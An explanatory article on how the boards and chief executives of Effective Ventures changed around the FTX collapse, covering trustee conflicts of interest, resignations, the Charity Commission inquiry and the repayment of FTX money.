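# Boards and chief executives of Effective Ventures before and after the FTX collapse

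## What Effective Ventures was and how it was governed before November 2022

Effective Ventures (EV) is the shared name of two affiliated charities: Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), or EV UK, and Effective Ventures Foundation USA, Inc., or EV US. Together they were the legal home of about a dozen projects in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The projects included 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's conferences and online forum. Others worked on the governance of artificial intelligence, advised wealthy donors or made grants.

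One of EV's larger funders was the philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. At that point, two of EV's trustees (board members, who are legally responsible for controlling a charity) also had roles in FTX's philanthropy, and neither charity had a chief executive. Most of this happened because EV outgrew its management. The founders set it up to hold two small organisations, and its management changed very little while its projects and funding multiplied.

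### From "CEA" to Effective Ventures

In 2011 effective altruists in Oxford had two main organisations, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge donations to effective charities. Both needed a legal form, so their members created an umbrella organisation called the Centre for Effective Altruism. *Charity Inquiry* (2024), a report by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, gives 23 February 2012 as the date it became a company and 20 November 2012 as the date it became a registered charity. The Centre is a company limited by guarantee, so it has members instead of shareholders, and its trustees are also its company directors.

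Companies House's *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)* lists Toby Ord, Nick Beckstead and William Crouch, the philosopher now known as William MacAskill, among the company's directors in early 2013. Until February of that year, the company's registered office was Giving What We Can's address in Oxford.

The umbrella organisation then began running its own projects: conferences, support for local groups, the online forum and a community health team. People also used the name "CEA" for the part of the organisation that ran these projects. So "CEA" meant that part in "CEA runs the conference", but the whole umbrella organisation in "80,000 Hours is part of CEA".

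The trustees eventually renamed the umbrella charity and left the old name to the project. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) gives 17 August 2022 as the date of the change to "Effective Ventures Foundation", but Companies House issued the certificate on 25 August. A company's new name takes legal effect when the certificate is issued, so 25 August is the better date, and 17 August is probably when the decision was made. The charity added "(UK)" on 10 February 2023. Its American affiliate, previously Centre for Effective Altruism USA Inc., also took the Effective Ventures name some time after June 2022.

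Outsiders could easily have missed all this. The operations team, EV Ops, mentioned the new name in a September 2022 post about its own rebranding, saying the board wanted to stop people confusing the legal entity with the project inside it. A reader asked whether CEA was now EV or a part of EV, and was told that the legal entity had changed its name, that the public-facing organisation had not, and that the team hadn't wanted to make a big deal of it. Three months later, when FTX was bankrupt and reporters were writing about "the Centre for Effective Altruism", people in the movement were still explaining the difference to one another.

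### What a fiscal sponsor does

By then EV had become a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends projects its legal status, bank accounts and staff contracts, and is legally responsible for what they do. For example, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, left the University of Oxford in November 2021 and joined EV at about the same time.

GovAI had no legal existence of its own, so it could not own money, sign a lease or employ anyone. Donors who wanted to support it gave to EV, and the money then belonged to EV. EV kept it in a restricted fund, which a charity may spend only on the purpose for which the donor gave the money. GovAI's fund started the year to June 2022 empty, received £5,613,273 and paid out £701,523, leaving £4,911,750. GovAI's director ran the research and chose the staff, and EV signed their contracts.

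The arrangement let a new project start work without first founding a charity. Because EV had an arm in each country, a project could hire staff and receive tax-deductible gifts in both Britain and the United States. It also got operations support from EV Ops, which had begun as two people inside CEA, became a fairly independent unit at the end of 2021, and had six teams by September 2022. EV Ops then described itself as close to capacity but still invited new projects to apply.

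The drawback was shared liability. A restricted fund limits what EV may spend the money on, but it does not make GovAI a separate party shielded from lawsuits against EV. Anyone suing over GovAI's conduct would have had to sue EV. If another project had accepted a gift that someone later sued to recover, the claim would also have been against EV, which held GovAI's money and employed its researchers. Every project would have borne some of the legal cost and bad publicity, including those that had never dealt with the donor.

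Projects could also come to depend on one another's money without any lawsuit. At the end of June 2022 the fund for the Forethought Foundation, a hosted research project, had a deficit of about £2.1 million because the project had spent more than donors had given for it. A grant after the year's end covered the deficit. The Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high-school students, left EV during the following year, and by June 2023 its fund at EV UK was £1,403,659 in deficit. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* shows that the charity covered this deficit with a transfer from unrestricted funds, the money that no donor had tied to a purpose.

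### The projects and the money

In November 2022 EV hosted the eleven projects below and three individuals doing independent research. The income column shows what each project's restricted fund received in the year to June 2022, combined across both charities.

| Project | Work | Host | Income, year to June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Careers research and advice | Both | £5.7 million |
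| Asterisk | Quarterly magazine | EV US | £0.6 million |
| BlueDot Impact | Online courses | EV UK | No fund yet |
| CEA | Conferences, local groups, EA Forum | Both | Counted in general funds |
| EA Funds | Grants to charities and small projects | Both | £51.2 million |
| Forethought Foundation | Global priorities research and its promotion | Mainly EV UK | £1.1 million |
| Giving What We Can | Giving pledges and a donation platform | Both | £1.3 million |
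| GovAI | Research and training in AI governance | Mainly EV UK | £5.6 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advice to large donors | Both | £12.5 million |
| Non-Trivial | Educational programme for teenagers | EV UK | £0.8 million |
| Wytham Abbey | Conference venue | EV UK | £17.0 million |

The same two charities ran a magazine, a grant-maker that paid out tens of millions of pounds and a historic building that EV UK had bought in April 2022. These projects differed widely, including in their appetite for risk and publicity. EV had no stated policy on how much risk a project could take, and it had not decided what would happen if one project endangered the rest, for example by attracting a scandal or running out of money.

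EV UK's income tripled from £18.6 million in the year to June 2021 to £55.7 million in the year to June 2022, then rose to £62.0 million in the year to June 2023 despite FTX's collapse. The Charity Commission's online register, in *Financial history Effective Ventures Foundation*, lists £140.57 million for 2022, but that total combines both charities and includes a one-off book entry of £27.8 million for the assets of EV US, which EV UK had taken over at the start of the year.

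ProPublica's *Effective Ventures Foundation Usa* collects the tax returns of EV US, the American side of Effective Ventures. EV US had revenue of $21.7 million in 2020 and $75.8 million in the year to June 2022. The projects' combined budgets came to more than $100 million. Most of the income came from individual donors and from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker.

### Two boards and no chief executive

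Five people were trustees of EV UK when FTX collapsed:

- William MacAskill, one of the directors of 2013
- Claire Zabel, on the register since July 2019
- Owen Cotton-Barratt, appointed in March 2020
- Nick Beckstead, appointed on 1 July 2021
- Tasha McCauley, appointed the same day

Toby Ord left on 29 July 2022. Later Companies House filings and the charity's accounts confirm that all five were still in office that November, though all have since left.

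EV US had a smaller board. Its tax return for the year to June 2022 lists three trustees: Beckstead, Rebecca Kagan and Nicole Ross. The next year's return, which covers November 2022, lists all three again, with Beckstead as chair. It also lists Eli Rose as assistant secretary but gives no joining date, so the return does not show whether Rose was on the board when FTX collapsed. Ross had a paid job at CEA, one of the projects she oversaw as a trustee.

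EV UK and EV US were formally separate charities with separate boards, but the separation was blurry in practice. Beckstead sat on both boards, and Joshua Axford was secretary to both charities. From 1 July 2021 until 7 December 2022, EV UK was also the "sole member" of EV US, which gave it control much as a sole shareholder controls a company. EV US was therefore legally a subsidiary of EV UK on the day FTX failed. The two charities wrote down the terms of their relationship only afterwards.

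Neither charity had a chief executive. EV US's tax returns listed Max Dalton as "president", but nobody in either charity had the job of running EV as a whole. Each project had a director who looked after its daily work, and the trustees handled anything that concerned several projects or the legal entity itself. The trustees were volunteers with other commitments, and they made executive decisions by board vote. At EV UK, a resolution that one trustee opposed usually went back for further discussion. This practice is sensible for a board that meets a few times a year to supervise a manager, but it slows decisions when the board has to do the managing itself.

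The trustees worked more hours than most charity boards, but they divided those hours among a dozen projects, so each project got less attention than it would have had from an ordinary board of its own. EV UK did not adopt a formal scheme setting out which powers the board had delegated, and to whom, until early 2023.

Below the boards, EV had few legal or finance staff. Its one in-house lawyer started in July 2022 and covered every project that operated in the UK. EV US had no full-time in-house lawyer. EV UK had no dedicated finance team until 2022, as the Charity Commission noted when it criticised the charity's controls more broadly.

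EV UK's trustees had recognised problems with its governance and had begun to address them before FTX collapsed. EV UK amended its articles of association early in 2022 to speed up decisions. It hired a lawyer, approved a standard way of reviewing project directors' performance, and in October began to require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest. It had also scheduled a review of its governance and the make-up of its board for the last quarter of 2022, when FTX failed. The trustees had not yet taken more expensive steps, such as hiring someone to run the organisation.

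### The ties to FTX

EV had ties to FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, before FTX existed. Tax returns collected by ProPublica list him as treasurer of the future EV US from 2013 to 2015, when it had little or no income, and then as a board member until at least 2018. The 2019 return lists him as a former board member. He was on neither EV board by the time FTX money arrived.

Two trustees held roles in FTX's philanthropy while serving on EV boards. Beckstead, who sat on the boards of both EV charities, was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, the exchange's philanthropic arm. MacAskill, a trustee of EV UK only, was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, a grant-making fund created by the FTX Foundation. Beckstead's position was more awkward because he ran an organisation that gave money to both charities he helped govern. EV UK's accounts disclosed £1,478,708 in donations from the FTX Foundation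 during the year to June 2022 as a related-party transaction.

That sum was under 3 per cent of EV UK's income for the year. More came later, and in November 2022 EV UK held £3.3 million and a further $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. This was a large sum for a charity, though on these figures FTX was far from being EV UK's main funder. The figures cover only money already received, and EV was also counting on millions more from FTX over the following years.

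During 2022, some projects spent against grants that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet transferred. A stand-alone charity that did this would have run short of cash and had to stop. EV's projects could continue because they shared one pool of cash, so they were in effect spending unrestricted money that EV had not committed to any of them. The grants would replace this money if FTX kept its promises, but otherwise EV would bear the loss. EV had no clear procedure for dealing with a project that had used up its own funds.

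On 11 November 2022 FTX Trading Ltd, which operated the exchange, and a number of its affiliates filed for bankruptcy. The promised grants would not arrive, and EV might have to return the FTX money it already held.

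## How the trustees and chief executives changed after the collapse

Within three months of FTX's bankruptcy, each of EV's two charities had a chief executive. Replacing the seven people who sat on the two boards at the time of the collapse took longer, but all of them had left within two years. Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned over sexual misconduct and Rebecca Kagan over disagreements with her colleagues. Nick Beckstead and William MacAskill had withdrawn from so much board business that they could contribute little. The other three had wanted to leave for some time but stayed until EV found successors.

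### Two interim chief executives

Howie Lempel began running EV UK in the second week of November 2022, while on leave from his job as chief executive of 80,000 Hours. He had studied law for two years, worked on white-collar crime at the Manhattan district attorney's office and been an early employee of Open Philanthropy, EV's largest funder. EV US appointed Zachary Robinson, Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, on 30 January 2023.

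The boards announced both appointments that day in *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF* (2023), which Cotton-Barratt and Kagan wrote for them. Lempel had already been in charge for about eleven weeks, and the boards apologised for not saying so sooner. They explained that FTX's collapse had caused legal and financial problems for the charities as a whole, which no project director could deal with. They also said the trustees had ended up doing much of the daily management.

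Robinson later said that the appointments cut the number of main decision-makers from seven to two. Both boards still met for an hour twice a week for many months. Robinson spent little of his own time on FTX itself and more on the knock-on effects, such as finding trustees and managers. Some colleagues argued that EV was too busy to recruit, a view he came to think was mistaken. One team member left during a lull in early 2023, believing the worst was over, but several new problems arose almost immediately.

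### The separation of EV UK and EV US

On 7 December 2022 EV UK gave up its position as sole member of EV US, and from then on neither charity controlled the other. They drew up an affiliation agreement covering the independence of each board and how the two charities would share resources and communicate.

Robinson's main reason for the change was regulatory. Each charity answers to the authorities of its own country, and an unclear relationship between them invites questions that take time and legal fees to answer. He did not think FTX had directly caused the separation, but the collapse had made EV look harder at its governance. He also thought EV should have separated the charities years earlier. It now had to pay lawyers extra to work quickly, and it struggled to find staff for the work. One person told him they wanted a career writing policies of this kind, but not at a charity under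 such close scrutiny.

EV UK controlled EV US for the first five months of the financial year, so its accounts should have included EV US's results up to 7 December. EV UK left them out from 1 July, and its auditors qualified their opinion only on that point.

In practice the two charities remained closely linked. Beckstead sat on both boards for another eight months, and EV Ops continued to serve projects on both sides of the Atlantic.

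### Why Cotton-Barratt and Kagan resigned

In February 2023 *TIME* magazine published an article about sexual misconduct in effective altruism. One woman described inappropriate behaviour by an unnamed "influential figure" who had arranged her flight to Britain for a job interview. Julia Wise, a community liaison at CEA, told both boards that the man was Cotton-Barratt, and he resigned from EV UK on 11 February. The four remaining trustees, including Zabel and Beckstead, wrote in *EV UK board statement on Owen’s resignation* that the incident had happened more than five years earlier and that Wise had known of it since 2021.

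The two boards hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate, and published their conclusions in *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health* (2024). They found that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that in at least one case he had continued unwanted contact after being asked to stop. They banned him from Effective Ventures' activities for two years from his resignation. Cotton-Barratt called his actions "wrong and harmful" and accepted the findings as broadly accurate, although he had told the boards that the finding about repeated contact confused him.

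The case also exposed a weakness in how EV handled complaints about its own trustees. Wise was a friend of Cotton-Barratt and worked for CEA, a project his board helped to oversee. She had told part of what she knew to Toby Ord, then a trustee of EV UK, and to Nicole Ross, her manager and a trustee of EV US from 2022, but she spoke to them as colleagues rather than as trustees. The full boards learned of the complaint only after the *TIME* article. Wise had no policy to follow on when to take a complaint to the boards. The boards found that her team had made important but unintentional mistakes, and ordered it to write rules on conflicts of interest and on when to escalate a complaint. Ross recused herself from the boards' deliberations.

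Kagan's departure from EV US became public in April 2023. In *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* (2023), EV attributed it to her disagreement with the boards' strategy and approach over the previous few months, and said she planned to explain further. A year later, in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (2024), she wrote that she had disagreed with both the board and the movement's leaders, particularly over what they did before and after the FTX crisis. She alleged that some leaders had ignored warning signs about Sam Bankman-Fried while promoting him as a good person, and had shown no interest in reform after the fraud came out.

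She named none of these leaders and did not identify the board decisions she had opposed, so her statement is hard to check. She supported EV's later decisions to repay FTX money and release its projects. She had put off writing because it had drawbacks for her and she doubted it would change anything.

### The long recusals of Beckstead and MacAskill

Beckstead and MacAskill had both held roles in FTX's philanthropy, and from early November 2022 they recused themselves from anything to do with FTX. Their recusals extended far beyond the bankruptcy, because FTX's collapse was important background to many of EV's other decisions. In *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* (2023), Beckstead explained that he had missed "a substantial fraction of business on both boards" when they most needed active members. He left both on 23 August 2023.

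MacAskill left EV UK's board on 21 September. He had announced earlier in the year that he intended to leave and had meant to wait for new trustees, but recruitment took longer than EV expected, according to *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK* (2023).

Readers asked why the two had stayed so long, and one found it hard to understand how a trustee with such wide recusals could take nine months to step down. The boards were very small without them. After Cotton-Barratt resigned, only Tasha McCauley and Claire Zabel could take part in EV UK's decisions about FTX, and no third trustee joined them until late May. On the American board, only Kagan and Ross could take part in such decisions until Kagan left.

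The Charity Commission was later satisfied that EV UK's trustees had acted to resolve their conflicts of interest with FTX. Beckstead and MacAskill recused themselves from decisions about FTX, but nobody replaced them in making those decisions. If they had resigned at once, the boards would have had no more people to deal with FTX and fewer to deal with everything else. EV can be criticised more strongly for taking so long to recruit new trustees than for keeping the two on its boards.

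### The new trustees and how EV vetted them

EV US elected Robinson and Eli Rose, a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy, before the April 2023 announcement. EV UK's first new trustee was Lincoln Quirk, a co-founder of Wave, a financial technology company working in Africa. *Lincoln Quirk has joined the EV UK board* (2023) describes him as a member of the effective altruism community for more than a decade.

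McCauley and Zabel had wanted to leave since about the beginning of 2023. They left in early 2024, when Rose moved from the American board to the EV UK board. Johnstuart Winchell, who ran an advertising organisation for non-profits, joined it the same day but had left by the end of June. Patrick Gruban, a former co-director of Effective Altruism Germany, joined on 20 March, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees Effective Ventures Foundation*.

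**EV UK**

| Person | Post | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Howie Lempel | Interim chief executive | November 2022 to December 2023 |
| Rob Gledhill | Chief executive, later director of operations | From 1 January 2024 |
| William MacAskill | Trustee | Founding trustee, to 21 September 2023 |
| Claire Zabel | Trustee | July 2019 to March 2024 |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Trustee | March 2020 to 11 February 2023 |
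| Nick Beckstead | Trustee | 1 July 2021 to 23 August 2023 (also a founding trustee) |
| Tasha McCauley | Trustee | 1 July 2021 to early 2024 |
| Lincoln Quirk | Trustee | From 23 May 2023 |
| Eli Rose | Trustee | From 9 February 2024 |
| Johnstuart Winchell | Trustee | 9 February 2024 to no later than June 2024 |
| Patrick Gruban | Trustee | From 20 March 2024 |

**EV US**

| Person | Post | Period |
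|---|---|---|
| Zachary Robinson | Interim chief executive, then chief executive | From 30 January 2023 |
| Zachary Robinson | Trustee | From spring 2023 |
| Nick Beckstead | Trustee and chair | In office at the collapse, to 23 August 2023 |
| Rebecca Kagan | Trustee | In office at the collapse, to spring 2023 |
| Nicole Ross | Trustee | 2022 to early 2024 |
| Eli Rose | Trustee | Spring 2023 to February 2024 |
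| Anna Weldon | Trustee | From 1 February 2024 |

Quirk, Rose and Gruban were still EV UK's trustees when the charity signed its latest accounts in January 2026. EV US had four trustees in October 2024, and Robinson was still its chief executive. He thought both boards were too small for a charity with a long future, because a single resignation or conflict of interest could make decisions difficult.

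EV had once looked for trustees who were familiar with effective altruism and had a background in fields such as philosophy. It now gave more weight to experience of running organisations and made integrity an explicit criterion. The existing trustees interviewed candidates, who also declared their conflicts of interest and listed any controversies that might surface about them. EV reviewed candidates' social media and contacted their referees and other people who had worked with them. It also gave the heads of its projects a chance to object.

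Another new step was to ask CEA's Community Health team, where Wise worked, whether it had concerns about a candidate. This check would not have kept Cotton-Barratt off the board, because he joined in 2020 and the woman from the *TIME* article went to Wise in 2021. The new rules on escalating complaints matter more in a case like his.

After McCauley and Zabel left, EV UK had an all-male board. Quirk told a reader that he too would have liked a better gender balance, but that the old trustees could not leave until EV found replacements. He thought it acceptable to prioritize replacing them, even if the new trustees were not ideal in every way. He also argued that the balance would matter less once the projects had their own boards.

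### Gledhill's new title and Robinson's two jobs

Rob Gledhill succeeded Lempel at EV UK on 1 January 2024. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2026) states that he was chief executive during the year and "later became the Director of Operations", though the front of the report still lists him as chief executive officer. The trustees gave no reason for the change, but the job was shrinking as projects left, and EV UK's average staff fell from 109 to 68 in a year. His duties seem to have changed little, since the trustees now delegate the charity's daily operations to the director of operations.

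Ben West had been running CEA since April 2023 (Centre for Effective Altruism, *Ben West appointed as Interim Managing Director*, 2023), and in early 2024 Robinson became its permanent chief executive. Robinson also remained chief executive of EV US, which hosted CEA, but he cut back his work there and passed many of his duties to Gledhill.

Robinson conceded that EV US and CEA should ideally have had separate chief executives, because of the demands on his time and the conflict of interest. EV had searched for a successor at EV US and, by his account, found nobody with enough operational experience and knowledge of the trade-offs. He argued that the two organisations' interests largely coincided while CEA was still part of EV. When their interests differed, for example over the terms of CEA's departure, he said he would disclose the conflict and recuse himself when appropriate.

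Recusal is a reasonable way to handle a single negotiation, but it works less well for everyday decisions. Robinson ran one of the projects EV US hosted, and as head of EV US he had to be fair to all of them, including when they competed for the time of its lawyers and accountants. If he had recused himself from every such decision, EV US would have had no working chief executive. The arrangement was tolerable mainly because EV was closing and Gledhill had taken over much of the work.

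### Were the boards too close to Open Philanthropy?

When EV US announced its new trustees in April 2023, a reader pointed out that all four board members, Beckstead, Robinson, Rose and Ross, had worked at Open Philanthropy, and that Rose still did. The reader called this "a conflict of interest nightmare" and doubted that such a board could balance the interests of the wider movement. Another reader noted that Robinson and Ross were also EV employees, which gave them a further reason to sit out some votes.

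The facts support much of this complaint. Lempel had also worked for Open Philanthropy. When Ross left the American board, EV US had just recruited Anna Weldon, Open Philanthropy's director of internal operations. CEA later hired her as its chief operating officer. Zabel, an EV UK trustee, worked for Open Philanthropy throughout the crisis, and Rose still worked there when he joined the EV UK board.

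Effective Ventures disclosed that Zabel and Rose had "significant influence" over some of Open Philanthropy's funding decisions about EV UK's projects. Rose was one of only three trustees in the year to June 2025, when Open Philanthropy gave £7.08 million of the £11.24 million EV UK received in donations and grants. That was 63 per cent of the total, up from 47 per cent the year before.

Beckstead's role at the FTX Foundation had created a similar conflict of interest, but EV UK depended much more on Open Philanthropy, which gave far more. A trustee in Rose's position might hesitate to oppose his employer or favour EV when advising on grants.

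The complaint applies less to EV UK after March 2024. Quirk and Gruban did not work for Open Philanthropy, and they made up two-thirds of the board from the middle of that year. Gruban had a different conflict of interest, because he used to help run Effective Altruism Germany, which received £425,508 in grants from EV UK in the year to June 2025. The trustees reported that he took no part in approving those grants.

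EV's boards had also begun asking trustees to declare conflicts of interest before every vote. Robinson reported that trustees often recused themselves even when the rules did not require it, and he worried that they might be doing so too often and losing useful votes. There is no public evidence that a trustee improperly swayed a decision in Open Philanthropy's favour, although outsiders would have had little chance of noticing if one had.

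Robinson responded to such complaints by saying that suitable candidates were scarce. Trustees needed to understand the movement, and the people who understood it best tended to work for its main organisations or know those who did. The posts were stressful, took far more time than an ordinary trusteeship and attracted public criticism. English charities can rarely pay their trustees. Until EV settled with FTX's bankrupt companies, it also could not show candidates the confidential legal advice from which they would have learned what they were taking on.

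This helps explain why EV accepted people with conflicts of interest, particularly in early 2023, when the American board was very short of members. It is a weaker explanation for early 2024, when EV had spent much of a year recruiting and still chose another Open Philanthropy employee for a board that already had close ties to that funder.

### The restrictions on speaking about FTX

In November 2022 EV began to require its staff and trustees to get central approval before saying anything in public about FTX, including on podcasts and the movement's online forum. The two boards adopted this rule on the advice of outside lawyers, and the chief executives later helped to run it. Robinson mostly deferred to colleagues who knew more about the subject, which he later thought might have been a mistake.

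The lawyers repeatedly warned that public statements carried serious legal risk. FTX's bankrupt companies might sue to recover their money and could use a careless remark against EV. EV's leaders were also unsure how much FTX money they had. To work it out, they needed to establish which companies counted as part of FTX, which EV charity had received each payment and how much the projects had already spent.

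The projects' shared liability made the problem worse, since a statement by someone at CEA could have increased the legal costs of a project that had nothing to gain from discussing FTX. EV also found it difficult to explain the risks to staff, because doing so might have lost it legal privilege, the right to keep a lawyer's advice confidential in court. Privilege covers less in Britain than in the United States, but lawsuits are more common in the United States. By sharing advice between the two charities, EV risked having only the weaker British protection while facing the higher American risk of lawsuits.

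EV loosened the policy in stages. It made small changes in late December 2022, and from February 2023 staff needed approval only to discuss EV's legal structure or its relationship with FTX. By October 2024 the restrictions covered the legal structure, the details of the FTX settlement and its legal implications. Some employees did not understand the changes, or were still afraid, and continued to say less than the rules allowed.

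MacAskill, the most prominent person affected, tried many times to publish something about FTX while he was a trustee, but EV's lawyers strongly advised the charity not to let him, partly because of an ongoing investigation. Robinson thought a personal lawyer would probably have given MacAskill the same advice, though MacAskill might have weighed the risk differently. MacAskill's account appeared in spring 2024, more than six months after he left the board.

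Robinson believed that the policy had seriously damaged the movement's ability to understand what had happened and reduced trust in its leaders. But he was "very unsure" whether adopting it was a mistake, because it might have protected people from undeserved lawsuits, and EV's leaders had too little legal experience to overrule their lawyers confidently.

That is a good defence of the first few weeks, but it weakens over time. By Robinson's own account, EV's leaders were fairly confident all along that the policy was too strict, and when they pressed the lawyers for their reasons, they often found the advice too broad. They put off a proper review because other work seemed more urgent and they kept underestimating how long the legal proceedings would last.

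The boards also put off explaining the policy. In January 2023 they had promised a post about why they had said so little. Cotton-Barratt and Kagan started drafts, but both soon resigned. Robinson meant to finish the drafts but prioritized other things, and he didn't publish a detailed explanation until October 2024.

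## The inquiry, the investigation and the repayment of FTX money

EV UK reported itself to the Charity Commission on 19 November 2022, eight days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The Commission's inquiry lasted until May 2024 and found no misconduct by the trustees. In the meantime, EV repaid everything FTX had given it in 2022, and a law firm investigated whether anyone at EV had known about the fraud. The firm found no sign that anyone had. Neither the Commission nor the law firm gave a public account of what EV's leaders had heard about Sam Bankman-Fried before FTX collapsed.

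### How the inquiry unfolded

The Commission expects charities to report serious incidents immediately. These are events that cause or risk significant harm to a charity's money, work, reputation or people. EV UK told the Commission about the £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money it held, and about Beckstead's and MacAskill's roles in FTX's philanthropy. The Commission asked for more detail, and on 2 December the trustees replied that they had excluded both men from decisions about the bankruptcy and now classed them as "non-participating" trustees.

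The remaining trustees ring-fenced the FTX money so that no project could spend it. They could not safely return it either. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, anyone who deals with money they suspect came from crime risks committing a money-laundering offence, and returning the money can count as dealing with it. EV UK therefore applied for a "defence against money laundering", a clearance that protects the applicant from prosecution, and the National Crime Agency granted it.

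On 19 December the Commission opened a statutory inquiry, which gave it the power to demand documents and answers from EV UK and third parties. It could also have appointed a manager to run the charity, or replaced the trustees. It announced the inquiry in January 2023 and said it had no indication of wrongdoing by the trustees at that time.

Some people in the movement feared that the inquiry would end very badly for EV UK. One reader skimmed ten of the Commission's older inquiry reports and found that four of the charities had closed and that the Commission had acted against trustees, or replaced them, at four more. But the reports were a poor guide to EV UK's prospects, because the Commission seemed to publish them for only about half of its inquiries, and many of those cases had begun with obvious misconduct.

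The inquiry soon also covered a former trustee's conduct before he joined the board, which EV UK reported in another serious incident report on 12 February 2023, the day after Cotton-Barratt resigned. The Commission did not name the former trustee, but the dates and the description fit Cotton-Barratt. It credited the trustees with investigating promptly and updating their safeguarding policies, but thought the policies could be more robust and used its legal power to give formal advice on 3 January 2024. The Commission described the case as an "isolated serious incident", which is hard to reconcile with the EV boards' finding that Cotton-Barratt's misconduct was repeated.

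The inquiry also seems to have disrupted routine work. EV UK missed the legal deadline for its 2022 accounts. When a reader asked about this in *Why have CEA Effective Ventures Foundation not filed*, a new board member replied that the Commission knew about the delay and that the investigation was probably the cause.

### What the Commission found

The Charity Commission published its report on 22 May 2024. It concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the charity's money after the collapse, had complied with their legal duties and had cooperated fully. It found no evidence that any conflict of interest over FTX's gifts had gone unmanaged, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

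The findings about the years before the collapse were more critical. EV UK's governing document had rules on conflicts of interest, but the charity gave trustees and staff no formal training or guidance on what counted as a conflict or how to report one. New trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022. At times it was unclear whether Beckstead and MacAskill were acting for EV UK or for the FTX Foundation. EV UK also had financial policies that it did not follow or regularly review as its income grew.

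EV UK had no formal process for identifying conflicts of interest, so it probably kept few records of them, which makes the Commission's favourable finding harder to interpret. The finding is a good reason to believe that neither man abused his position, but weak evidence that EV UK handled conflicts well.

EV UK's public statement (Effective Ventures, 2024) welcomed a finding of "no wrongdoing" but left out the missing training and the neglected financial policies. Gledhill's announcement to the movement, *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK* (2024), did mention the lack of a formal process for conflicts of interest. After a reader offered a "less rosy" interpretation, Gledhill summarised the findings more fairly, saying that EV had been operating below the standard the Commission would expect in several areas and had since fixed the problems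 to the Commission's satisfaction.

The inquiry did not cover EV US, which was outside the Commission's jurisdiction. EV US had received 84 per cent of the FTX money that went to the two charities in 2022. The Commission had no part in the negotiations over repayment, and its report does not discuss what EV's trustees had heard about Bankman-Fried's character.

### The settlements with the FTX estate

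A bankrupt company's estate can often recover money that the company gave away before it failed, and share it among the creditors. American law generally allows this when the company was insolvent and received nothing of similar value in return. The estate does not have to show that the recipient knew anything was wrong. A firm that sold computers to FTX in good faith could defend the payment by showing that FTX received goods of similar value, but a charity that received a gift could not. Claims on older gifts are weaker, partly because of time limits and partly because it is harder to show that the company was already insolvent when it made them.

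*FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reported that in November 2023 FTX asked a Delaware bankruptcy judge to approve a settlement under which EV US would pay more than $22.5 million. Habryka told the movement about the court filing in *Habryka's quick takes*, and other readers worked through its terms. EV US had received $22.54 million in 2022 and about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019. It would return all of the 2022 money, and the estate would drop its claim to the earlier money.

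One reader suspected that EV US had no workable defence for the 2022 gifts but was in a much better position on those of 2018. The 2018 gifts were more than four years old when FTX went bankrupt, and it was less clear that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, had been insolvent that early. The estate also gave up its right to demand documents from EV US, but kept that right against EV UK.

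Robinson announced on 13 December 2023 that both charities had settled. Between them they had paid $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. Five months later the Charity Commission's report gave a figure of only $4,246,503.16. Habryka thought the two numbers seemed to conflict, but guessed correctly that the Commission had counted only EV UK's payment. The rest is EV US's share:

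| Charity | Repaid to the FTX estate |
|---|---|
| EV UK and EV US together | $26,786,503 |
| EV UK | $4,246,503 |
| EV US (the difference) | $22,540,000 |

The difference matches the $22.54 million in the court filing. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) recorded its own payment as an exceptional cost of £3,340,021 in the year to June 2023. The charity told the trade press the sum was $4.3 million, rounded up, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* (2024).

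TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) gives a larger figure for FTX's gifts, with $13.9 million to CEA and $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy. Those two amounts alone total $31.8 million, more than both charities repaid. The magazine probably counted grants that FTX had promised but never paid.

Most of the money that EV US returned had been meant for CEA and Longview. Another $2.5 million had been meant for the Atlas Fellowship, and about $750,000 each for Giving What We Can and the Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds. Some projects had already spent FTX money, so EV needed other funds to repay the full amount. Robinson said that everything EV paid came either from FTX or from donors who knew about the settlement and supported using their money for it. EV did not use new donations, and no project had to contribute more. EV did not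 name the donors. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy had covered the cost, which is plausible because Open Philanthropy was EV's largest funder, but EV has not confirmed it.

Repaying the full amount was expensive, but a long court case would have left every project unsure how much money it had, and EV would have been fighting to keep the proceeds of a fraud. The estate also pursued other recipients, and in October 2024 it settled with another charity, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and with Evolve Bank. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024) put the combined value at about $21 million. The bank's share was $12.77 million, which leaves roughly $8 million as the charity's share.

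### The Mintz investigation

Soon after the collapse, EV asked the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX and Alameda. Jason Halperin, who led the work, had spent eleven years as a federal prosecutor in the New York office that prosecuted Bankman-Fried. His team reviewed tens of thousands of documents, interviewed dozens of people and finished in September 2023. They found no evidence that anyone at EV, including trustees, employees and project leaders, knew about the fraud.

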